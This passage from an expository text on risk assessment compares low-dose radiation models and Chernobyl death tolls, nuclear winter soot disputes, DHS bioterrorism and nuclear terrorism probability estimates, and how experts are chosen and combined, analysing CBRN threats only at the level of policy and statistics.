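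The choice matters most when a very large number of people each receive a very small dose. Suppose 100 million people each receive 1 mSv. Their collective dose, the sum of the individual doses, is 100,000 person-sieverts.

| Model | Calculated cancer deaths |
|---|---|
| Linear, 5% per sievert | 5,000 |
| Linear, 10% per sievert | 10,000 |
| Threshold at 10 mSv | 0 |
| Hormesis | Fewer than with no radiation |

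About 20 million of these people would die of cancer anyway, so nobody could detect an extra 5,000 deaths. Even if researchers knew exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without the radiation, they would need to follow about 26,000 people exposed to 100 mSv before the extra deaths amounted to twice the typical chance variation. The number of people needed rises a hundredfold with each tenfold cut in the dose, to 2.6 million at 10 mSv and about 260 million at 1 mSv.

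A threshold is also hard to define. Everybody receives natural radiation, about 250 mSv over a lifetime by one estimate. If a threshold of 10 mSv applied to a person's total dose, almost every adult would already have passed it, and any further dose would add to their risk. Supporters of a threshold therefore have to define it another way, such as by the dose received within a short time, before cells can repair the damage.

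### Chernobyl's death tolls

The best-known estimate comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. According to *Chernobyl*, by the World Health Organization (WHO), the forum's experts concluded in 2005 that radiation could eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the people with the highest exposures. WHO later published a wider estimate for the three countries. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a briefing by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) on a study from 2006, covers most of Europe.

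Critics of the nuclear industry produced larger figures. Gronlund (2011) estimated the worldwide toll for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* Ian Fairlie, a radiation consultant, calculated a toll for Europe, which the anti-nuclear organisation WISE summarises.

| Estimate | People counted | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2005 | About 600,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Up to 4,000 |
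| WHO, 2006 | The same people and several million in other contaminated areas | 9,000 |
| IARC | Most of Europe, until 2065 | 16,000 |
| Gronlund | The world, with no end date | 27,000 |
| Fairlie | Europe | 40,000 |

All five estimates use a linear model without a threshold, so disagreement about thresholds cannot explain the tenfold difference between them. The second row differs from the first mainly in counting more people, and its toll is roughly double. Adding the rest of the world and removing the end date then triples the toll. Fairlie's toll is larger than Gronlund's, even though he starts from a smaller collective dose (400,000 person-sieverts against 465,000), because he assumes 0.1 deaths per sievert and she assumes a little under 0.06.

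These estimates are less precise than they look. IARC's range was 6,700 to 38,000 deaths, which includes both WHO's 2006 estimate and Gronlund's. Gronlund suggests it may be best to cite only orders of magnitude.

A threshold would affect the rows differently. The groups in the first row received average doses of roughly 10 to 100 mSv, so a threshold at 10 mSv would leave most of the 4,000 deaths in place. It would remove nearly all the other deaths. Fairlie's collective dose averages only about 1 mSv for each of the roughly 400 million people in the contaminated parts of Europe. The choice of model therefore changes the total for Europe or the world by up to a factor of ten, but changes the figure that WHO publicised much less.

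IARC found no increase in Europe's cancer rates that it could clearly attribute to Chernobyl, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. This is weak evidence against the linear model, because the 16,000 deaths the model predicts would be too few to detect in those rates. If a fifth of Europe's roughly 570 million people eventually die of cancer, the predicted deaths would add about one to every 7,000.

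Some scientists think nobody should publish such totals. In 2008, the UN's scientific committee on radiation decided not to project deaths among people who received low doses from Chernobyl, because it judged the uncertainties unacceptable. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses the linear model to set dose limits but advises against multiplying trivial doses by huge populations. Their caution is justified if readers will take the result as a count of actual deaths. But leaving people who received low doses out of a total has the same effect as assuming a threshold, and readers may not notice the assumption.

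A few much higher estimates come instead from comparing death rates in more and less contaminated regions. In 2009 Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues used this method to attribute 985,000 deaths up to 2004 to the Chernobyl accident, treating much of the difference between regions as an effect of radiation. But poverty, alcohol and the collapse of the Soviet Union also changed death rates. The comparison can isolate the effect of radiation only if the regions were otherwise alike, which is doubtful.

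### What studies of nuclear workers found

Nuclear workers provide better evidence because they wear badges that record their doses. The largest study, INWORKS, covers 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) found that their deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) rose by 52% per gray. For the radiation these workers received, a gray is about the same as a sievert.

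Few workers received a dose close to one gray. At an average dose of about 20 milligray (mGy), the slope implies a 1% increase in deaths from solid cancer, or very roughly 300 of the 28,089. The team also repeated the analysis using only lower doses.

| Cumulative doses included | Increase in solid-cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
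| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The results up to 100 mGy are hard to reconcile with a threshold near that level. Below 20 mGy, the data are compatible with a benefit, no effect, or far more harm than the usual model predicts. Most people exposed to Chernobyl's fallout received much less than 20 mGy, so even INWORKS provides little direct evidence about them.

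The study also suggests that the usual slope may be too low. Regulators have traditionally assumed that a dose spread over years does only half to two-thirds as much harm as the same dose from a bomb. Richardson and colleagues found no sign of this reduction. Berrington estimates that, if they are right, 100 mSv would cause ten extra deaths per 1,000 people instead of five. Fairlie used the higher slope for Chernobyl.

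The researchers did not know who smoked, so they checked indirectly whether smoking had distorted the results. Leaving out lung cancer reduced the increase only slightly, to 46% per gray, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking often causes, showed little relation to dose. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Richard Wakeford, an epidemiologist at the University of Manchester who reviewed the paper for the journal, raised a more difficult problem. Cancer deaths rose by 20% per gray among workers hired before 1958, but by 122% per gray among those hired later. Early workers tended to have higher doses but less reliable records. He asked whether the difference came from poor measurements, unrecorded kinds of radiation or something unrelated to radiation, and argued that researchers need an answer before they can rely on the slope.

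Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025), in *Worker studies and their interpretation*, replied that groups of workers need not all have the same slope, because they differ in age, smoking and other ways. They doubted that bad dose records explained the difference, since bad records should also have distorted the results for leukaemia, which hardly varied with the date of hiring. But leukaemia is much rarer, so a difference would be harder to detect. Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*, found that lung cancer seemed to account for much of the pattern, which suggests that changes in smoking may be involved. That explanation is plausible but unproven, and until somebody confirms it, the sixfold difference between the two groups is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval of 27% to 77%.

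A study of American shipyard workers points the other way. Tao, Curriero and Mahesh (2025), in *A landmark contribution to radiation and cancer epidemiology*, describe their earlier research on 153,930 radiation workers. Those who received up to 25 mSv were 5% less likely to die of a solid tumour than those who received none. Tao and colleagues want researchers to re-examine the linear model but advise caution about this result.

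The caution is sensible. If 25 mSv or less really cut cancer deaths by 5%, the benefit per sievert would be about four times the harm that INWORKS found. It seems more likely that the two groups differed in some other way, perhaps because healthier workers got the jobs that involved radiation.

### Reconsidering the model in US regulation

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) rule, which requires companies to keep reducing doses that are already below the legal limits. A 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory, which Tao and colleagues quote, said studies had "consistently failed to demonstrate statistically significant adverse health effects" below 100 mSv. But INWORKS had reported such an effect in 2023.

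The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, keeps the linear model because there is no scientific consensus on a threshold and no alternative that a regulator could use. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, well below the 50 mSv a worker may receive in a year. A limit set just under such a threshold would be much stricter than the present one.

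The proposal would abolish ALARA. The general dose limits would stay the same, but companies would have to take specific steps only as doses approached those limits, and could apply for higher limits on public doses in individual cases. The NRC argues that "reasonably" in "as low as reasonably achievable" has lost its meaning and that companies spend large sums to avoid trivial doses. Fortune (2026) reports that the Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for its own sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC is removing a protection while accepting the science behind it.

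This objection has some merit, because most workers now receive far less than the limit. Under the linear model, an extra 10 mSv a year for 30 years would add 1.5 percentage points to a worker's chance of dying of cancer. But companies could keep their existing programmes, so doses might not rise.

The NRC's figures allow a rough test of whether the new rule is worthwhile. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a cost threshold for reducing doses. A rem is 10 mSv, so at a risk of 5% per sievert this is about $10 million for each death avoided. The NRC expects the rule to save companies and regulators about $10.5 million a year. The harm would outweigh those savings if collective doses rose by more than about 2,000 person-rem a year, enough to cause one death. This does not settle the question, because the NRC did not quantify some other benefits,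 such as faster development of reactors. But it shows that the argument is now mostly about costs and how companies will behave, since both sides accept the linear model as a basis for regulation.

### How a nuclear war could cause famine

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires that would produce soot. Some of the soot might rise above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. There it would absorb sunlight for years, leaving the ground colder, darker and drier. Harvests would fail, and people far from the war could starve. Scientists call the severe form of this cooling nuclear winter. These steps do not depend on how likely a nuclear war is.

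*Nuclear Winter*, a 1983 paper by Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, gave the first detailed estimate of the cooling a nuclear war could cause. It calculated that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a 5,000-megaton war. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the winds that would bring warmth from the oceans.

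Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included winds and some of the oceans' warming effect. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they found that summer temperatures would fall by well under half as much, a milder result that people called "nuclear autumn". They gave the most apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability", but still expected serious damage to farming, because a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a crop. The two teams disagreed mainly about how the atmosphere would respond to the smoke.

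Estimates of how long the effects would last rose again because newer climate models could follow soot as sunlight heated it and lifted it into the stratosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 bombs of about the size dropped on Hiroshima. They assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25 °C on average for several years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues added models of crops and fisheries. They calculated that if international trade stopped, this war would leave 255 million people without food after two years, and a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot would leave more than five billion without it.

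### The Los Alamos challenge

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, examined the same war between India and Pakistan. They simulated a burning city rather than assuming how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. They calculated that the fires would produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier estimate of five million, but that the vast majority would stay below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

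The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with the earlier group's assumption of five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere and got similar cooling, so the two groups largely agreed about how soot affects the climate. They also largely agreed about how much soot there would be. Nearly all of the difference between their results came from how much of it they expected to rise above the rain.

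Robock and colleagues objected that the simulation used a suburban part of Atlanta, with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that it covered too short a time. Reisner's team ran further simulations with more fuel and stood by its conclusion. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel. The soot stayed low and soon disappeared when there was little to burn, but with much more fuel it rose high enough to cool the world noticeably, for fewer years than Robock's group had calculated. This makes it hard to accept either the five million tonnes or the Los Alamos result for every city.

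Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Los Alamos exists to maintain nuclear weapons and several nuclear winter researchers campaign against them. Their motives matter less here than in many disputes because each side published the assumption that the other rejects.

The US National Academies reviewed the evidence for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee examined the steps from the weapons used to the effects on society and found large gaps in knowledge at many of them, including what would burn, how the fires would behave and how high the smoke would rise. It did not endorse any one estimate, and recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios, much as the seven teams did for the ammonia store.

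### Finding the assumption that matters

An assessor comparing two very different death tolls should first make both calculations cover the same people, period and event. This step removes much of the difference between the Chernobyl tolls. The assessor should then swap the remaining assumptions one at a time, as the Los Alamos team did when it ran its own model with the other group's soot assumptions. If one swap closes most of the gap, that assumption deserves attention. If none does, several assumptions may be interacting, and swapping them in pairs can show which.

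Then the assessor should ask what observation could settle the question. For soot, researchers could afford some useful observations, such as surveying how much there is to burn in the cities a war might destroy and comparing fire models with real fires. In 2017, sunlight lifted smoke from Canadian wildfires from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, which supports the claim that soot keeps rising once it is high enough, but doesn't show that smoke from a burning city would get that high. The smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 mostly stayed low, but separate oil fires heat the air differently from a city burning all at once. The fires that destroyed dozens of Japanese cities in 1945 are more similar. Climate records show no clear cooling after them, but any effect could have been too small to detect.

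Counting cancers cannot show the effect of very low doses of radiation, because no study can follow 260 million people with accurate dose records and rule out every other difference between them. Longer studies of workers could reduce the uncertainty between 20 and 100 mSv, especially if they explained why the date of hiring matters. Below that, the answer would have to come from biology, and experts disagree about what the biology shows. *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* (2024) argues that extra breaks in DNA do not necessarily indicate harm, because cells also break DNA when they regulate genes normally. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold was unlikely, because it would require cells to repair all the damage perfectly.

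When no observation can settle the matter in time, the assessor can at least report the disputed deaths separately. For Chernobyl, the assessor would report up to about 4,000 deaths among the people with the highest doses, and then perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 more if the linear model holds down to 1 mSv. A single total would hide that most of the estimated deaths depend on an assumption nobody has been able to test.

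## Estimating deliberate attacks: biological, chemical and nuclear terrorism

A terrorist who finds one target well guarded can switch to another or give up, whereas guarding one pump does not make another more likely to fail. Analysts also have very few past attacks to count, so their estimates vary even more than estimates of accident risk. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not. Another political scientist, John Mueller, put the chance that a group would succeed if it tried at less than one in a million.

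### What 59 experts thought

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) examined whether specialists agreed about the danger of biological attack. The US government had just paused funding for the influenza research that Fouchier and his critics were arguing about. Part of that argument was whether such research could help somebody make a weapon, and the answer depends on whether anybody is likely to try.

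In a Delphi study, 59 American experts estimated how likely a large biological attack was within ten years. Participants in such a study see the group's answers after the first round and may revise their own. After the second round, the answers still ranged from close to zero to near certainty, with an average somewhat above one half. They also varied with the experts' training and age.

The answers are so scattered that their average matches hardly anyone's opinion. The differences by training and age are another reason for caution about the estimates. Some specialists may know things that others don't, but age has no obvious bearing on how often attacks happen. Many participants probably relied on general beliefs about technology and terrorists formed during their careers.

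The ten years ended in 2025 without a publicly known attack of this kind. This counts against anyone who was 95% sure of one, because they gave this outcome only a 1 in 20 chance. It provides almost no evidence about whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate, because experts who gave either would have expected no attack.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to replace such overall judgments with a calculation. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess biological threats every two years, and it completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the assessment's event tree, which ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the resulting deaths. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the group's choices,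 such as which target and which of 28 biological agents it would pick. Computer models then estimated how many people would die. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had used the same method for events such as valve failures rather than terrorists' decisions.

The main result was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths. DHS scaled the figures so that the total risk came to 100. An official could see that one agent accounted for, say, a fifth of the risk, but not whether the total was ten or ten thousand deaths a year.

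DHS asked the National Academies to review the method. Their committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The main objection was that experts had assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions. The committee thought the probability of a choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", so analysts should describe what terrorists want, can do and can see of the defences, and then work out what they would choose.

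The committee also found the model needlessly complicated. The experts had to give a range of probabilities for each event, although the average of each range would have produced the same result. The epidemic models needed data that did not exist for many of the agents. David Banks, a statistician on the committee, complained in a talk for NISS, a statistics institute, that the model took several days to run. Officials could not easily use such a model to compare defences.

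Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrated the main objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of aircraft, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This is not quite fair to the method, because the total probability over all targets and weapons can be large even when each detailed scenario is unlikely. The method has more trouble accounting for what happens after somebody acts on the results.

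### Two targets

Suppose terrorists are considering two targets. Without extra protection, an attack would kill 1,000 people at target A and 600 at target B. Experts judge that there is an 80% chance the terrorists will choose A and a 20% chance they will choose B. The government can afford to guard one target heavily, which would cut deaths there by 90%, or to guard both lightly, which would cut deaths at each by half.

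| Defence | Expected deaths if the 80% and 20% stay fixed | Deaths if the attacker sees the defences and picks the deadlier target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 1,000 |
| Guard A heavily | 200 | 600 |
| Guard B heavily | 812 | 1,000 |
| Guard both lightly | 460 | 500 |

Guarding A heavily is clearly best only if the probabilities stay fixed. The 80% was estimated for an attacker who faced an unguarded A. An attacker who can see the guards goes to B instead and kills 600 people, three times as many as the assessment predicted. Guarding both lightly is the best choice in the second column, although it looks wasteful in the first.

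Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that secrecy about the defences does not remove the problem, because attackers can also study their own plans. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for either plan. An attacker who knows only the odds of success would choose B, which favours spending everything on B. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B would work has a 40% chance of learning that it would not, and then tries A instead. Against that attacker, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both plans saves 576,000.

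If the attacker can learn little, concentrating on B is right after all. If the attacker can investigate both plans, there is a 28% chance that they will discover neither would work and give up, so in this example better information makes an attack less likely. Reactor assessments have no counterpart to this effect, because reactor components don't make decisions.

### The department's answer

In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) denied that its method ignored terrorists' reasoning. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, and that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had said at a meeting that a single probability could reflect all of that. It can, but only for the defences the analysts had in mind. If the government changes the defences, it has to ask the analysts for new probabilities.

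DHS also objected that the committee's alternative assumed that terrorists would always find the most damaging option. After years of modelling, the US government could not always predict what a biological attack would do, so a terrorist group could hardly do better. Modelling the group's choices would require data on what it *believed* about the consequences, which nobody had.

That is a strong objection, as the two-target example shows. Guarding A heavily remains the better choice unless the chance that the attacker notices the guards and switches to B exceeds about 72%, assuming the 80% and 20% hold otherwise. A planner who always assumes a perfectly informed attacker will sometimes spread the money too thinly. The committee knew its approach was conservative and considered that good management, which is a defensible preference.

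DHS's replies on other points varied in strength. It said the committee had criticised the wrong epidemic model, one that DHS was considering for 2008. In 2006 it had used a model of that general type for only six of the 28 agents. It traced the mistake to an email from Marc Lipsitch, later one of Fouchier's critics, who had heard only part of one presentation. It also pointed out that a simpler analysis, run alongside the main one, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. Its defence of the scaled results was weaker. It said that the White House wanted relative risks and that removing the scaling would take the "push of a button", but in that case it could easily have given officials both scaled and unscaled results.

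Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes DHS made for 2008 would alter the committee's judgment. The argument then moved to journals, where neither side was neutral. Gerald Brown had served on the committee, and Steve Bennett managed the assessment for DHS. Bennett also co-wrote the main defence of the method, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). Even he and his colleagues said that terrorists may adapt to defences and that this was a major challenge, and they suggested game theory as an additional tool.

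DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible. It changed how it calculated relative risk and planned to include economic losses, but kept the basic method. According to The Regulatory Review, Detlof von Winterfeldt, another author of the defence, later said that DHS had considered game theory and other approaches but that probabilistic risk analysis had become predominant. GAO reported that laboratory research has improved the assessment's data on eight agents since 2010. This research helps estimate how many people an attack would harm, but not whether anyone will attempt one.

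The assessments had a modest influence on planning. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004. They had directly informed two of the department's 12 response plans and indirectly informed another seven.

### Nuclear terrorism, premise by premise

Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so estimates of its probability depend entirely on reasoning about the steps an attack would require. Allison made his forecast in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), assuming that governments continued on their existing path. In 2006, Matthew Bunn, a colleague at Harvard, built a simple model that roughly multiplied the number of capable groups by how often each would try to get nuclear material, and then by the chances of obtaining it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. With inputs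 that Bunn called illustrative, the result was 29% over ten years, or about 3.4% a year. By coincidence, Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of experts also produced 29% over ten years (Johns Hopkins APL, 2024), but Lugar had asked about any nuclear attack, including one by a state.

Mueller, of Ohio State University, counted about 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome, one after another. With a 50% chance at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Mueller considered a one-in-three chance more realistic, which lowers the odds to less than one in three billion.

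| Premise | Allison and Bunn | Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group wants a nuclear weapon | Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought one | Their efforts were small and came to nothing |
| It can obtain the material | Many sites were poorly guarded, and there were about 20 confirmed cases of theft or loss | Most cases involved small amounts, and a buyer is likely to meet a swindler or the police |
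| It can make a weapon | A well-organised group might manage a crude one | A skilled team would have to work in secret for a long time without error or betrayal |
| It can deliver the weapon | Borders are hard to police | Every further step is another chance of discovery |

Bunn estimates the chance of at least one attack in a decade, while Mueller estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If ten groups each tried once in a decade, Mueller's one in a million per attempt would become a one in 100,000 chance that at least one succeeded. To reach Bunn's 29% with the same ten attempts, each would need about a 3.4% chance of success, which is still about 34,000 times Mueller's figure.

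Most of this gap comes from multiplying 20 barriers as if they were independent, much as Fouchier multiplied eight safeguards. But a group that is rich, patient and disciplined enough to overcome the first barrier is more likely to overcome the others. Suppose that one group in 100 has a 90% chance at every barrier, and the rest have slightly under 50%. The average chance at each barrier is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group overcomes all 20 is now about 1 in 800. Mueller's conclusion depends on there being no group this capable, while Bunn's depends on there being one or two.

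Bunn's model has fewer steps, which makes it easier to see how the result depends on the inputs but harder to see how much judgment goes into each number. Halving three of the inputs would cut the yearly risk by a factor of eight. Bunn thought this mattered less than it might seem, because even a 1% chance over ten years would justify substantial action. If an attack killed 100,000 people, that 1% would mean 1,000 expected deaths per decade, compared with one under Mueller's estimate of one in 100,000. The dispute therefore affects how much governments should spend, unless Mueller's estimate is too low by a factor of hundreds.

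### The record since the forecasts

Allison's decade ended in 2014 and Bunn's in 2016, both without an attack. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) treats Allison's and Lugar's forecasts as notorious failures. That is harsh, because an event with a 50% chance of happening should fail to happen half the time. Someone who in 2004 thought Allison and Mueller equally likely to be right should have lowered the probability that Allison was right to about a third after one decade without an attack, and to a fifth after two. With the same even starting odds, the probability that Bunn's lower estimate was right would fall only to about a third after two such decades.

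The forecasts were also conditional. After 2004 governments removed material from many vulnerable sites, and between 2010 and 2016 they held four summits on nuclear security. Allison could argue, perhaps rightly, that the warning helped prevent an attack. But Mueller would have predicted no attack with or without the removals, so the absence of one does not show which explanation is correct.

In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (2009) notes that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this prediction. The commission had accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were rudimentary.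 No attack on the scale it feared took place. In 2013 people posted letters containing the poison ricin to American officials, without seriously harming anyone, and a generous definition of a weapon of mass destruction could count those. Such a forecast therefore needs to specify a minimum number of casualties so that people can judge whether it came true.

### Skill that comes from practice

Much of the disagreement about biological attacks concerns tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing something, often beside someone who can already do it. In the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014), Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, contrasts it with the explicit knowledge in articles and textbooks and argues that American assessments largely neglect the tacit kind.

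Vogel's main example is the government advisory board that considered in 2011 whether Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka should publish their influenza experiments. The board studied the manuscripts and talked to both scientists, but did not visit their laboratories or interview in depth the teams that had done the work over several years. It therefore could not judge how much the results depended on skills that the manuscripts did not describe, and so could not say whether a terrorist group could repeat the experiments.

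Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) by studying past weapons programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones. She argued that results depended heavily on management, teamwork and whether specialists could share what they knew. States with money and trained staff struggled with these for years, and a terrorist group would find them harder still because it has to hide and keep its members apart.

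The opposing view is that technology steadily reduces the skill required. Companies sell services and equipment that do work scientists once did by hand, and more people learn the basic techniques each year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) counted more than 1.5 million people who co-wrote a scientific article involving genetic techniques over eight years, almost 180,000 of whom co-wrote five or more. Parnell and colleagues also thought the technical barriers "not insuperable, even for small groups or individuals".

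The count of authors shows that basic competence is common, but it doesn't show that many of these people could make a weapon, and the paper says far fewer actually engineer organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, on the other hand, relies mostly on weapons programmes from before 2000, and Vogel's main example dates from 2011. Their evidence that skill mattered is good, but it cannot show how much a new tool has reduced the need for skill, which is the question assessors now have about AI. According to GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave the necessary skills to another 10% of science graduates and helped them plan.

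### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Two cases come up in nearly every version of this argument. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. The cult had also tried for about four years to produce and spread two biological agents, and failed. It was rich, its members included trained scientists, and the police largely left it alone for years.

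*Biological Threats* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) takes Aum's failure as evidence of how hard biological weapons are, since few groups will ever have Aum's advantages. Others reply that the cult was erratic and badly managed, that a more competent group could have done better, and that the cult did succeed with a chemical weapon.

Aum's failure fits both readings, because a single failure is very weak evidence. Even if half of all groups like Aum would succeed with a biological weapon, one failure would not be surprising. The skeptics have a stronger case when they also cite the difficulties of state programmes, although those programmes had different aims and made far larger quantities.

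In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The FBI concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

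People worried about bioterrorism see the anthrax letters as proof that one person can carry out a deadly biological attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation draws nearly the opposite conclusion, since the anthrax appears to have come from a laboratory far better than anything a terrorist could build. If the FBI was right about the attacker, both views are partly correct. Skill was a real barrier, but he already had it. The case is therefore poor evidence about what an untrained group could do, but good evidence that an assessment should cover people who work in laboratories as well as terrorist groups, because he belonged to no such group.

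### Few cases and many secrets

The databases of past attacks are too small to settle these questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives counts from one of them:

| Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 387 | 89 |
| Attackers used an agent | 214 | 23 |
| 100 or more casualties | 11 | 0 |

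Biological plots may be no less likely than chemical ones to cause mass casualties, even though none of the 89 in the database did. If they had the same 3% chance as chemical plots, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 89. The count of zero also depends on the database starting in 1990, which excludes a 1984 attack in which a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food. *From pandemics to preparedness* lists 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. Analysts who use different definitions and dates therefore start from different frequencies.

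Statisticians can extrapolate from past attacks by assuming that very large attacks follow the same pattern as smaller ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) did this for attacks as deadly as those of September 11. Given the number of recorded attacks, it estimated a 2.3% chance that at least one chemical or biological attack would have been that deadly, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. For explosives, the chance was 37%. The paper urges strong caution in using these figures as forecasts. Doing so would assume that future attackers will use the same weapons about as often as past ones did.

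Secrecy makes the record still harder to interpret. Governments do not publish every plot they stop, and a group may consider a weapon and give up without anyone else learning of it. An official who has seen classified evidence can say that outsiders underestimate the danger, and the outsiders cannot check. The 2006 assessment was secret until DHS declassified parts of it for the committee's report. DHS and the committee disagreed about whether the committee's leaders had received the full document before publishing a mild interim review in 2007, which called the method "adequate but incomplete". There are good reasons for such secrecy, because a list of a country's weakest points would help an attacker, but it means that few independent experts can look for errors of the kind that outside reviewers found in the Reactor Safety Study.

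The disagreement continues. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that many experts think the United States is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. In an article on CGSR's 2026 reading list, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead states to start weapons programmes. The two views are compatible, because vulnerability depends on what an attacker could do, while the number of programmes depends on what governments decide. An assessor who treats evidence of vulnerability as evidence about the number of programmes will overestimate the risk, and one who takes the absence of attacks as proof that nobody could carry one out may underestimate it.

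## Choosing, questioning and combining experts

When there have been too few accidents or attacks to estimate a risk from past events, analysts ask experts. The result depends on whom they ask, how they put the question and how they combine the answers. In the 1980s two American organisations asked different specialists about earthquakes at the same nuclear plants. For the Peach Bottom reactor, the two sets of answers led to average estimates of meltdown frequency that differed by a factor of 25. The method of combining answers can matter just as much. Estimates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 have an arithmetic mean of about 1 in 300 and a geometric mean of 1 in 10,000.

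### Discipline and employer

For *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories.

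Toxicologists show a similar pattern. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes a survey, first published in 1992, of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. Those who worked in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests can predict effects on people. But when asked about an animal test that had found evidence of cancer, they were less confident than the others that the result applied to people.

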